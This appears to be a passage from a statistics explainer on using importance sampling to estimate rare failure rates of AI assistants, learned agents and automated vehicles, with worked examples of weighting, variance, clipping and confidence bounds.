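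Importance weights can also make judge errors more serious. Suppose again that the judge wrongly flags one in 200 harmless responses. In 1,000 generated tests, it would flag about 1.5 harmless responses to ordinary requests. At a weight of 3 each, these count as 4.5 failures, while all 83 genuine failures together count as only 3.8. The weighted failure rate is then 0.88%, the same wrong figure this judge would produce in real use. One false alarm on an ordinary request outweighs more than a hundred genuine failures on manipulative ones, so a developer who can recheck only a few flagged responses should start with those with the largest weights.

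### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Sometimes the evaluator can compute P or Q only up to a constant factor. For one of their methods, Wu and Hilton multiply the probability of each input by a factor that grows with the model's score for the rare token. This makes the useful inputs more common, but the products no longer add up to one. To turn them into probabilities, the evaluator would have to divide by their sum over all possible inputs. With a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens, there are more than 10^93 sequences of 20 tokens, which is too many to sum over directly.

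Wu and Hilton can still draw from this distribution with a Markov chain, which changes an input one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change by comparing the old version with the new. Successive draws resemble each other, so they are not independent. The unknown constant cancels in the comparison of old and new versions, but it remains in the weights, so the evaluator knows only u(x) = c · w(x), with c unknown.

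The *self-normalised* estimator removes c by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tests:

Σ u(x_i) y_i / Σ u(x_i).

Since c multiplies both sums, it cancels. As n grows, the top divided by n approaches c · p and the bottom divided by n approaches c, so the ratio approaches p. Statisticians call an estimator with this property *consistent*.

Owen points out that the self-normalised estimator needs broader coverage, with Q positive wherever P is positive, even on inputs where the system never fails. Suppose manipulative requests make up 1% of P, and an assistant fails on 20% of them and on nothing else. If the developer tests only manipulative requests, each has a weight of 1%/100% = 0.01, and the ordinary weighted average gives the correct failure rate of 0.2%. The self-normalised estimator gives 20%, because the weights are all equal and cancel. The evaluator also can't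 use the average weight as a check, because the weights should average c, which is unknown, rather than 1.

The self-normalised estimator is biased in small samples. With a single test, the weight cancels completely and leaves the raw label, so the estimate averages 8.33% in the example, just as if the developer had used no weights. For larger samples from the original generator, its average is as follows:

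| Number of tests | Average self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.33% |
| 2 | 3.99% |
| 10 | 0.53% |
| 100 | 0.39% |
| True failure rate | 0.38% |

The bias arises because the sum of the weights is itself random. Ten generated requests have about a 3% chance of including no ordinary request, and then the sum is small and each failure on a manipulative request counts for far too much. For large n, the bias is approximately

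−(1/n) E_Q[w² (f − p)],

which in the example is 0.73 percentage points divided by n. At 1,000 tests that is less than a thousandth of a point, far below the sampling error. Surveys use similar ratios, and Rao likewise describes their bias as of order 1/n and negligible in large samples.

### Weights for whole texts

The evaluator can compute a weight for an entire text when both P and Q are language models. This is usually the case when the evaluation is about a model's outputs, such as how often it gives a certain kind of reply to a fixed prompt. The target distribution is then the model's own distribution of replies, and the proposal can be an altered version of the model.

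Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, define the weight of a reply as the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. Since each of these is a product over tokens, the weight is a product of ratios, one for each token:

w(x) = Π P(x_t | earlier tokens) / Q(x_t | earlier tokens).

To find P for a reply that the altered model wrote, the evaluator runs the original model over the finished text and records the probability it assigns to each token.

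Multiplying the probabilities directly doesn't work for long texts. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.3, the product is about 10^−523, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Both P(x) and Q(x) would come out as zero, with no meaningful ratio. Evaluators add logarithms instead:

log w(x) = Σ [log P(x_t | earlier tokens) − log Q(x_t | earlier tokens)].

With the self-normalised estimator, evaluators can subtract the largest log weight from every log weight before exponentiating. This scales all the weights by the same constant, which cancels when they are normalised.

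Small differences between the models accumulate quickly. If every token in a 200-token reply is 10% more likely under Q than under P, the weight is about 5 × 10^−9. Small errors in the token probabilities accumulate in the same way and can make the weight very inaccurate.

The probabilities must reflect the settings that produced the text. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model's raw probabilities for two possible tokens are 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 98.8% and 1.2%. If the target model runs at 0.5 but the evaluator calculates P from the raw probabilities, each occurrence of the unlikely token inflates the text's weight by a factor of 8.2, so three occurrences make it about 550 times too large.

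Many systems also truncate the distribution by excluding the least likely tokens at each step and rescaling the rest. If this removes 5% of the probability each time, every remaining token becomes about 5% more likely than its raw probability. An evaluator who ignores truncation in the proposal would make the weight of a 200-token text too large by a factor of nearly 30,000. Truncation can also break coverage, because the proposal can't generate a text that contains an excluded token, even if the target model can. Truncation in the target model is harmless as long as the evaluator gives zero weight to texts that the target's truncation rules out. Otherwise the estimate includes failures that the deployed system can't produce.

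These requirements rule out any model that returns only text. A service that reports the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens isn't enough either, because the text may contain other tokens and because converting to a different temperature requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. The two models should also split text into tokens the same way. If they don't, the same words correspond to different token sequences, and the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence that spells out the text.

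Some proposals avoid most of this work. Dorman and colleagues multiply the original model's probability for a text by exp(−λφ(x)), where φ(x) is a score such as how hard the text is to read, and λ sets the strength and direction of the skew. The original probability appears in both P and Q and cancels, so the weight is exp(λφ(x)) times an unknown constant. The evaluator can compute exp(λφ(x)) from the score alone and use the self-normalised estimator. Drawing texts from such a proposal again requires a Markov chain.

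## Variance, effective sample size and deliberate bias

A weighted failure rate is right on average, but any one evaluation can give a result far from the true rate. The typical error depends on the number of tests and on which failures have large weights.

### The variance of a weighted failure rate

Each test adds w(x)y to the total. Because the label y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the average squared contribution is E_Q[w² f]. Subtracting the square of the average contribution, p², gives the variance of one contribution, and taking the mean of n independent contributions divides it by n:

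Var(weighted failure rate) = (E_Q[w² f] − p²)/n.

For the generator in the example, ordinary requests add 0.00270 to E_Q[w² f], ambiguous ones 0.00027 and manipulative ones 0.00005. With 1,000 tests the standard error is 0.173 percentage points, slightly below the 0.195 points from 1,000 real requests. Almost 90% of the variance comes from ordinary requests. An average set of 1,000 tests contains only 0.3 failures on ordinary requests, but each one adds 0.3 percentage points to the estimate.

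The formula also shows when weighting helps at all, because

E_Q[w² f] = Σ P(x) f(x) w(x) = p × (average weight of the failures in real use).

When we sample directly from P, every weight is 1. A generator therefore gives a lower-variance estimate than direct sampling if the failures that occur in real use have an average weight below 1. In the example, just under a quarter of real failures are on ordinary requests, with a weight of 3. The others have much smaller weights, which brings the average down to 0.79.

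### The best mix of test cases

The lowest possible variance follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which here takes the form

(Σ P(x) √f(x))² ≤ Σ [P(x)² f(x)/Q(x)] × Σ Q(x).

The last sum is 1 and the one before it is E_Q[w² f], so the left side is a lower bound on E_Q[w² f] for any generator. The two sides are equal when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). For the assistant, this gives a mix of about 68% ordinary, 21% ambiguous and 11% manipulative requests. The table compares this mix with others at 1,000 tests.

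| Mix (ordinary / ambiguous / manipulative) | Expected failures found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real use: 90 / 9 / 1 | 3.8 | 0.195 |
| Proportional to P√f: 68 / 21 / 11 | 24 | 0.132 |
| Original generator: 30 / 30 / 40 | 83 | 0.173 |
| Proportional to Pf: 24 / 24 / 53 | 108 | 0.195 |
| Mostly manipulative: 5 / 5 / 90 | 181 | 0.422 |

The mix that produces the most failures gives the worst estimate of the failure rate. It yields 181 failures, but almost all of them are on manipulative requests, whose contribution to the total is already well known. The 50 ordinary requests in the test have a weight of 18 each and usually include no failure. Developers should therefore use one generator to collect failures for study and a different one to estimate the failure rate.

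Kim and colleagues give the ideal proposal as P(x)f(x)/p. This is exact only when f is always 0 or 1, meaning the input alone determines whether the system fails. When the system's answers depend on chance as much as the assistant's do, that proposal is no better than direct sampling, as the table shows. This probably matters little in their tests, where majority voting pushes f towards 0 or 1.

When f is 0 or 1, √f equals f and the ideal proposal gives an estimate with zero variance. Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove this in two steps in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. Every draw from this proposal is a failure, and every weight is P(x) divided by P(x)/p, which is p. A single test therefore gives the exact failure rate. Nobody can use the proposal directly, because computing Q(x) requires a complete list of the inputs that cause failures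 and p, the quantity being estimated.

The ideal is still worth approximating, for instance by learning a proposal from early test results. A rough approximation can be good enough if there are only a few types of request. Suppose the developer guesses failure rates of 0.2%, 1% and 10% for the three types, and two of the guesses are wrong by a factor of two. The resulting mix has a standard error of 0.136 points, barely above the minimum of 0.132. With free-form text, though, evaluators often lack even a rough guess for most inputs.

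Dividing by the sum of the weights means that no generator can reduce the standard error to zero. Owen notes that the best generator for the self-normalised estimator spends half its draws on failures and half on everything else. For a rare failure with rate p, the standard error from n tests is then at least about 2p/√n, which is 6% of the failure rate with 1,000 tests. Direct sampling is much less precise, with a standard error of 51% of the rate in the example.

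### Effective sample size

Evaluators often summarise a set of weights by its *effective sample size*,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals n if all weights are the same, and it is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the sum of the others. The formula comes from the case where all labels have the same variance and the weights are fixed. In that case, the effective sample size is the number of labels whose unweighted average would be exactly as precise as the weighted average. For large n, it is about n/E_Q[w²]. In the example, E_Q[w²] is 2.73, so 1,000 generated tests have an effective sample size of about 367.

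The weighted failure rate has the same standard error as a failure rate measured on about 1,260 real requests. It is therefore more precise than a rate measured on 400 real requests, although a developer looking only at this number would expect the opposite.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the error to how statisticians derived the formula. The formula is meant to estimate n times the variance under direct sampling, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. Neither variance is usually known, so the derivation approximates their ratio. One step drops a term for the relation between an input's weight and how far its label lies from the average. The resulting formula depends only on the weights and cannot exceed n.

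In the example, the missing term accounts for most of the difference. The average weight is 2.73 for requests in real use but only 0.79 for failures. The large weights belong to ordinary requests, which nearly always pass and so add nothing to the total. These weights still lower the generator's effective sample size.

The gap is much larger in an example of Owen's, which estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. When he made every task four times as long on average, 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one simulation had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that usually determine the finishing date. The effective sample size was about 7,470 from 200,000 simulations, or under 4%, although the variance of the estimate was about 1,200 times lower than with direct sampling.

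A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. The generator that writes only ordinary and ambiguous requests, half each, has an effective sample size of 599 per 1,000 tests, far higher than the original generator's 367, but it misses more than half of all failures. Under direct sampling, the effective sample size is always n, even if failures are so rare that the sample contains none.

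The same weights can also make one estimate more precise and another much less precise. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, considers a standard normal random number, which exceeds 2.326 about 1% of the time. Drawing from a normal distribution centred on 2.326 instead cuts the variance of the estimate of this probability by a factor of 37. But using the same draws to estimate the number's mean gives a variance 1,433 times higher than with direct sampling.

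Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity before applying the formula. For a yes-or-no failure, this means using only the weights of the failures:

(Σ w_i y_i)² / Σ w_i² y_i.

The result is an effective number of failures. The 83 failures from the generator are worth about 4.8 equally weighted ones, compared with 3.8 from direct sampling and 8.2 from the best mix. The relative standard error is roughly one over the square root of this number, or 46% for the generator. An evaluator has to calculate the effective number from the failures that turned up, so it is too optimistic when a rare failure with a large weight is missing.

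### Capping large weights

Since a few large weights cause most of the variance, an evaluator can reduce it by *clipping*, which replaces every weight above a chosen cap by the cap. If the developer caps the weights at 1, ordinary requests count once instead of three times and the other types keep their weights. The expected estimate falls from 0.38% to

0.3 × 1 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.025 × 20% = 0.32%.

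This is a bias of −0.06 points, but the standard error with 1,000 tests falls from 0.173 to 0.078. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and standard error, is √(0.06² + 0.078²) = 0.098 points, much less than without clipping.

More tests shrink the standard error and leave the bias as it is, so the advantage disappears as the test grows:

| Number of tests | Error without clipping (points) | Error with weights capped at 1 (points) |
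|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.173 | 0.098 |
| 6,650 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.061 |

The developer can't calculate the crossover at about 6,650 tests in advance, because it depends on the bias, which depends on the failure rate of the clipped inputs. But the developer can calculate from the weights how much of real use the cap removes. Here the average weight falls from 1 to 0.40, so the cap removes 60%. The bias is 60% times the failure rate of the clipped inputs. It is small in this example because ordinary requests fail only once in a thousand, which the developer would have to know from another source.

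Clipping can only lower the ordinary weighted failure rate, so the error makes the system look safer than it is. But clipping can raise the self-normalised estimate. Capping the weights at 1 reduces the sum of the weights proportionally more than it reduces the weighted failures, so the estimate approaches 0.32%/0.40 = 0.80%, about twice the true rate.

A cap that rises with the number of tests avoids permanent bias. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes a rule by Ionides that sets the cap at √n times the average weight, where n is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the cap would be about 32 in the example, so it would not change any of the weights. The rule limits extremely large weights but not moderate ones like the 3 for ordinary requests.

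### Smoothing the largest weights

With a weight for each individual text, the largest weights in a sample are mostly a matter of luck. A second sample of the same size might have a largest weight ten times as high. Ionides' rule gives all weights above the cap the same value, which Vehtari and colleagues found biases the estimate downwards. Their alternative, *Pareto smoothing*, uses the largest weights together to estimate how quickly such weights become rarer as they grow. It works as follows:

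1. Take the largest weights, either a fifth of the sample or 3√n of them, whichever is fewer. For 1,000 tests this is about 95.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. This is a family of curves that describes the upper tail of most common distributions, and its shape parameter k is larger when extreme values are more common.
3. Replace the largest weight by the value that the fitted curve predicts for the largest of 95, the next by the prediction for the second largest, and so on.
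4. Cap the new weights at the largest original weight.

In simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, the smoothed weights gave a lower mean squared error than the raw weights or Ionides' rule. The estimate of k also indicates how reliable the results are. If k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the usual standard errors are valid for large samples. Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the variance is infinite, but the smoothed estimates still converge fast enough to be useful. Above 0.7, the estimates and their error bars are unreliable.

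Pareto smoothing wouldn't help with the three types of request, since the largest 95 weights would all be exactly 3. Its diagnostic, k, also has the same weakness as the effective sample size, because it normally describes all the weights and not those of the failures specifically. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a second check for the quantity being estimated. When this quantity can be zero, they multiply each case's weight by √(1 + h²), where h is the quantity's value for that case. If h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this raises the weight of a failed case by only 41% and leaves the rest unchanged, so rare failures would hardly affect k.

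### Mixing in cases from the target distribution

Clipping bounds the weights after the test, at the price of bias. An evaluator can instead bound them beforehand by drawing a fixed share λ of the test cases from P itself. The test cases then come from the *defensive mixture*

Q_mix(x) = λP(x) + (1 − λ)Q(x).

Since Q_mix(x) is at least λP(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the estimate stays unbiased. Hesterberg, who proposed the method, usually sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. A low λ suits an evaluator who is estimating one small probability and trusts the proposal, and a high λ suits one who is estimating several quantities or isn't sure where the failures are.

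The developer could replace half of the generator's requests with real ones. The mix would then be 60% ordinary, 19.5% ambiguous and 20.5% manipulative, and the standard error with 1,000 tests would fall from 0.173 to 0.136 points, close to the minimum. For the generator that writes 90% manipulative requests, the same step would reduce the standard error from 0.422 to 0.170.

Owen shows that the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of direct sampling, however bad the proposal is. With λ = 0.5, the standard error is therefore at most about 41% higher. He adds that no such bound holds relative to the original proposal. For example, if f is 0 or 1 and the proposal is perfect, drawing half the tests from P raises the relative standard error from zero to about 3% with 1,000 tests.

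A defensive mixture also guarantees coverage, but any kind of test the generator never writes can come only from the draws from P. If the generator never writes manipulative requests and λ is 0.1, a set of 1,000 tests contains one manipulative request on average. The estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 0.465 points, more than twice that of direct sampling.

To calculate each weight, the evaluator must divide by the case's probability under the whole mixture, whichever part the case came from. Dividing by its probability under that part alone also gives an unbiased estimate, but the variance is higher and the weights are no longer bounded. Using the whole mixture requires samples from P and the value of P(x) for every case. Kim and colleagues have both, while a company with logs of real conversations has only the samples.

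### Confidence intervals for weighted failures

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on each side of the estimate. It can be much too narrow for weighted data, because the evaluator estimates the standard error from the same failures as the rate. About 74% of evaluations with 1,000 generated tests contain no failure on an ordinary request. Their failure rate estimates average 0.29%, with an estimated standard error of about 0.056 percentage points, a third of the true standard error. Across all evaluations of this size, the 95% interval includes the true failure rate only about two thirds of the time.

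A small estimated variance doesn't show that a reweighted estimate is accurate. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however badly the generator fits the target. The sample size in the proof is astronomically large, but they saw the same effect in an ordinary simulation. They reweighted tosses of a fair coin to represent 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. For up to a million draws, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small and gave a false impression of accuracy.

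They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if this average is below a threshold such as 0.01. This check can fail too. Suppose the generator picks uniformly from a million inputs, and one of them accounts for just over half of real use. Until the generator picks that input, all the weights are equal and the largest share is tiny. An evaluator could detect the problem because the average weight is about 0.5 instead of the expected 1, but only if they know the exact weights.

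Bounded weights allow an interval with a guarantee. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, point out that the standard binomial bounds don't apply, because a weighted failure is no longer 0 or 1. They adapt a result known as the empirical Bernstein inequality, which holds for any independent values in a known range. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is no higher than

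weighted failure rate + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted labels and W is the largest possible weight. (Their theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root, but their proof ends with this form.)

The guarantee is loose in small samples. For 1,000 generated tests with W = 3, β = 5% and typical results, the bound is 0.38 + 0.47 + 2.58 = 3.4%. Four failures in 1,000 real requests give an exact binomial bound of about 0.91%, even though direct sampling has the larger standard error. With 100,000 tests, the weighted bound is about 0.45% and the binomial bound is about 0.41%. A weighted test gives a tighter guarantee only if the proposal reduces the variance enough to offset the looser inequality.

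Dietrich and colleagues achieved this for a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. They drew 85% of the starting conditions from the target distribution and the rest from a region where they expected failures, so no weight could exceed 1.18. With a million simulations and β set to one in a million, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound was 1.43%. The true failure rate was about 1.37%.

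### How many samples long texts need

The cost of weighting grows very quickly with the length of a text. Chatterjee and Diaconis express it through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log weight in real use:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)].

They prove that an accurate estimate needs roughly exp(KL(P, Q)) samples. A sample well above this size is enough, but if it is well below, even the average of the weights will probably be far from 1. The result applies when the log weights of most real cases lie close to their average. "Well above" means that, on a log scale, the sample size exceeds the threshold by more than the typical spread of the log weights.

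For language models, the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so it grows in proportion to length. Suppose the average is 0.02 nats per token, which is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.) A text of 500 tokens then has a divergence of 10 nats and requires about e^10, or 22,000, samples. A text of 100 tokens requires about 7, and a text of 1,000 tokens about 485 million.

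A safe sample is larger than these thresholds. If the log weights of the 500-token texts are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 4.5 nats. Allowing a margin of one standard deviation raises the requirement from 22,000 texts to nearly two million. A typical generated text would have a weight of around 1/22,000, and a few texts with very large weights would bring the average up to 1.

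Planning by variance would require even more samples, because the usual variance-based figure, E_Q[w²], is about 485 million for the same texts. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) never exceeds E_Q[w²] and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. The theorem doesn't give a usable sample size either. Owen calculated that a guarantee with 95% confidence from one version of it requires 6.55 × 10^12 times exp(KL) samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

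For a rare failure, the evaluator wants an estimate of p with a small relative error, so the relevant divergence is between the failures in real use and the generator. With direct sampling this divergence is log(1/p), which gives the familiar requirement of more than 1/p samples. If one text in 100,000 is a failure, the divergence is 11.5 nats. A generator that differs from the real failures by 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens lowers the threshold from 100,000 samples to 22,000, but at 0.023 nats per token it has no advantage over direct sampling. A generator of long texts therefore has to resemble the real failures very closely, and producing failures often isn't enough.

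*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with an exact condition. It applies to a series of problems in which the sample grows while the failure may become ever rarer. The ratio of the estimate to the true rate approaches 1 if and only if w(x)/(np) approaches zero for a failure x picked at random from real use. The quantity w(x)/(np) is the amount that one such failure adds to the estimate, divided by the true rate. For the assistant with 1,000 generated tests, it is 79% for a failure on an ordinary request, and almost a quarter of real failures occur on ordinary requests. With 100,000 tests, it is 0.8%.

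## Input generators designed to find failures

An evaluator who has written down the target distribution can compute P(x) for every input, so the weights are exact for any proposal whose probabilities the evaluator can also compute. The remaining difficulty is choosing a proposal, because the ideal one depends on f(x), which nobody knows before testing. Researchers have approximated the ideal proposal using failures found during the test, the failures of weaker systems, and the internals of the tested system.

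### The cross-entropy method

Kim and colleagues learn their proposal from the model's failures. In one of their arithmetic templates, the model must calculate the combined length of several remoras attached to a sea animal as a percentage of the animal's length. The template has five blanks with 10, 3, 20, 30 and 5 possible values, which makes 90,000 problems. P is uniform, so each problem has a probability of 1/90,000.

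The proposal Q has a separate distribution for each blank and fills the blanks independently. It starts out uniform, and the *cross-entropy method* then changes it over ten rounds:

1. Draw a batch of problems from the current Q and run the model on them.
2. Keep only the problems on which the model failed. If there are none, leave Q as it is.
3. Weight each of these problems by P(x)/Q(x), and calculate what share of the total weight each value of each blank has.
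4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards these shares.

Without the weights in step 3, a value that Q favours would gain probability in every round because Q draws it often. The small steps in step 4 keep one unusual batch from dominating the result. After ten rounds, each blank still has 0.9^10, or 35%, of its original uniform distribution. With five blanks, no weight can exceed about 190. A defensive mixture that takes a tenth of its draws from P lowers this limit to 10. The evaluator then draws test problems from the mixture and calculates the weighted failure rate.

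The method works well when a few values account for most failures. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, which is one of 31 fractions that can fill the blank. A problem with 2/7 was therefore about 140 times as likely to cause a failure as a problem with another fraction. On another template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures involved a single cup of water, which the model tended to convert into 16 teaspoons.

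Kim and colleagues divided the number of problems that uniform sampling needs by the number that their method needs for a 99% confidence interval of the same width. The highest ratio was 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvests. No other combination of model and template had a ratio above about 17. With the largest number of votes per problem and a tenth of the draws from P, the median ratio was 4.6. The method did not reduce the number of problems needed on a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time.

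Majority voting explains much of this variation. For Qwen on the remora template, the saving rose from 3.7-fold with four votes to 16.4-fold with 16 votes. With more votes, failure depends less on chance and more on the problem itself, which is when the method's proposal works best.

The reported savings are also somewhat optimistic. They come from the batch sizes that turned out to work best, and only from settings whose intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't select settings this way.

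Even so, the method can distinguish between models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On the remora template with 16 votes, the estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen. The intervals were about ±0.002 percentage points and didn't overlap.

These intervals don't include the error that comes from reusing answers. To save computing, Kim and colleagues generated a fixed pool of answers to each problem (16 for Qwen, 32 for Gemini and 40 for gpt-oss) and simulated each vote by drawing from the pool with replacement. This can overstate the failure rate on problems that a model usually gets right. Suppose each answer to a problem is wrong 20% of the time and all wrong answers agree. A vote of 16 fresh answers fails 0.7% of the time, counting ties as failures. If the 16 answers are drawn from a pool of 40 instead, the vote fails about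 2.0% of the time on average, and if they are drawn from a pool of 16, it fails about 4.2% of the time. The rates are higher because some pools happen to contain many wrong answers. Part of Qwen's higher failure rate may therefore come from its smaller pool.

The templates are also small enough that no proposal is needed. Kim and colleagues ran every problem to build the pools, and any other evaluator could do the same with 100,000 problems. The method would be more useful for much larger sets of inputs, though failures there may be less concentrated. Kim and colleagues also left nine of the 27 combinations of model and template out of the comparison because they saw no failures in them. The lowest failure rate they could estimate was 0.017%, 17 times the 0.001% that "five nines" refers to.

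### Learning without enough failures

Step 2 shows why very rare failures are a problem. If the failure rate is one in 100,000 and each batch has 10,000 problems, ten rounds of uniform sampling produce one failure on average, and the proposal doesn't change until a failure appears.

Engineers usually avoid this problem by starting with an easier event. To estimate how often a car crashes, they can first learn which conditions bring it within two metres of another vehicle, then within one metre, and so on. This requires a graded measure of how close the system came to failing. Uesato and colleagues said they did not use the cross-entropy method because they had only a yes-or-no label for whether their humanoid fell.

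Uesato and colleagues instead learned from weaker agents, earlier versions of the humanoid that fell more often during training and whose falls had already been recorded. They trained a neural network to predict failure from the starting posture and details of the agent's version, such as how long it had trained. To draw a test case, they sampled a posture from P and kept it with probability √g(x), where g(x) is the predicted chance of failure. Otherwise they sampled again. Rejecting a posture takes little compute because only the predictor has to run.

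A posture that survives this step has the weight c/√g(x), where c is the average of √g over P. The evaluator can estimate c from many samples of P, which take little compute to draw, so the method doesn't need a formula for P(x). With a perfect predictor of the assistant's failures, it would keep 3.2% of ordinary requests, 10% of ambiguous ones and 45% of manipulative ones. This gives the best possible mix, which is 68% ordinary, 21% ambiguous and 11% manipulative. If the predictor overstates every failure probability by the same factor, that factor cancels in the weights, so the weaker agents only have to fail on the same inputs as the final agent and don't have to fail equally often.

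Uesato and colleagues compared the method with random testing on two tasks:

| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash (racing car) | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate (racing car) | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate (humanoid) | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

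The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The figures for estimating a failure rate are the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings are much smaller for estimation than for search because a search can stop at any failure, while an estimate needs draws from every region where failures are common enough to affect the rate.

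Better estimates also help developers choose between agents. Random testing found no falls for 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid, even after 500,000 episodes, so it couldn't rank those 36. With the predictor, the developers could pick a version more than three times as robust as the one they would otherwise have chosen.

Wu and Hilton took the missing graded signal from inside a language model. Before a model picks a token, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, so an evaluator can see how close an input came to producing the token of interest. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions that draw each token independently, such as random hexadecimal strings or fragments of Python code. For each combination, they selected 256 tokens that the model outputs with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They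 measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. (For the rarest tokens, even the reference value rests on only about four occurrences.)

Wu and Hilton tested two ways of building a proposal. The first uses gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the target token's score on average, then makes the helpful tokens more common at each position independently. The second is the Markov chain described earlier, which scores the whole input and so can favor combinations of tokens that work well together. They adapted it from an existing method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the evaluator can compute the weights.

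Two other methods extrapolate from the model's internals without searching for inputs that produce the token. The simpler one runs the model on random inputs and records how far the target token's score falls below the highest token score on each. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates how often the gap would be zero. The other method takes the model's internal vectors just before the final layer, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This assumes the parts are independent, and it turns 65,536 runs into up to 4.3 billion artificial vectors, enough to include some that produce very rare outputs.

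Both importance-sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods. The simpler extrapolation method hardly improved on guessing the same probability for every token. Among the importance samplers, the token-by-token method did better on smaller models and the Markov chain on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. However, many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve they had fitted to other tokens' true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have.

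Extrapolation might still be necessary when search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given hash is impractical, but estimating the hash's probability is easy if the hashes behave like random numbers. Their experiments don't show whether either approach works for realistic failures, which usually involve long responses and inputs whose tokens depend on each other.

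### Driving tests and estimated traffic

Engineers used importance weights to test automated vehicles before these studies of learned agents and language models. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) replaces the ordinary distribution of lane changes with one that makes crashes more likely, then weights the crashes to correct for the difference.

Longer drives are harder to reweight because the input is a sequence of events. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines a scenario as the states of all vehicles and the actions of the surrounding ones at every time step. It defines the crash rate as an average over the "naturalistic" distribution of normal traffic behavior. The weight of a drive is a product over time steps, so small differences at each step compound, as they do over the tokens of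 a long text.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to challenge the tested car. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing such vehicles, the team removed long stretches of ordinary driving from the training data and kept the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light. This gives the learning algorithm many more useful examples. It can also keep the weights from becoming extreme, because if the surrounding vehicles behave naturally the rest of the time, only the dangerous moments affect the weight. The team reports that tests ran between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

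Engineers have to estimate the distribution of real traffic, because nobody can write it down the way Kim and colleagues wrote down their arithmetic problems. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), Mcity's simulations rely on sensor data from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a category of methods that fit distributions to existing datasets and draw test scenarios from them.

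The weights are then exact for the fitted model of traffic but not for real traffic. Crashes often begin with rare behavior, which recordings contain the least information about. Suppose 60% of crashes begin with a driver running a red light, and the fitted model makes this half as common as it really is. The estimated crash rate would be 30% too low, and more simulated driving wouldn't reveal the error.

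### Choosing questions from a fixed pool

The target distribution is also known exactly when an evaluator wants a system's average failure rate on a fixed benchmark. Each of the N questions counts equally, so P(x) = 1/N. If running or grading the system is expensive, the evaluator can test it on only some of the questions. In *active testing*, the evaluator uses a predictor to choose the questions that seem most informative, then weights the results to correct for this choice.

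The weights need an adjustment because the evaluator asks each question at most once. If the m-th of M questions had a probability q_m of being the next choice, one standard formula gives it the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

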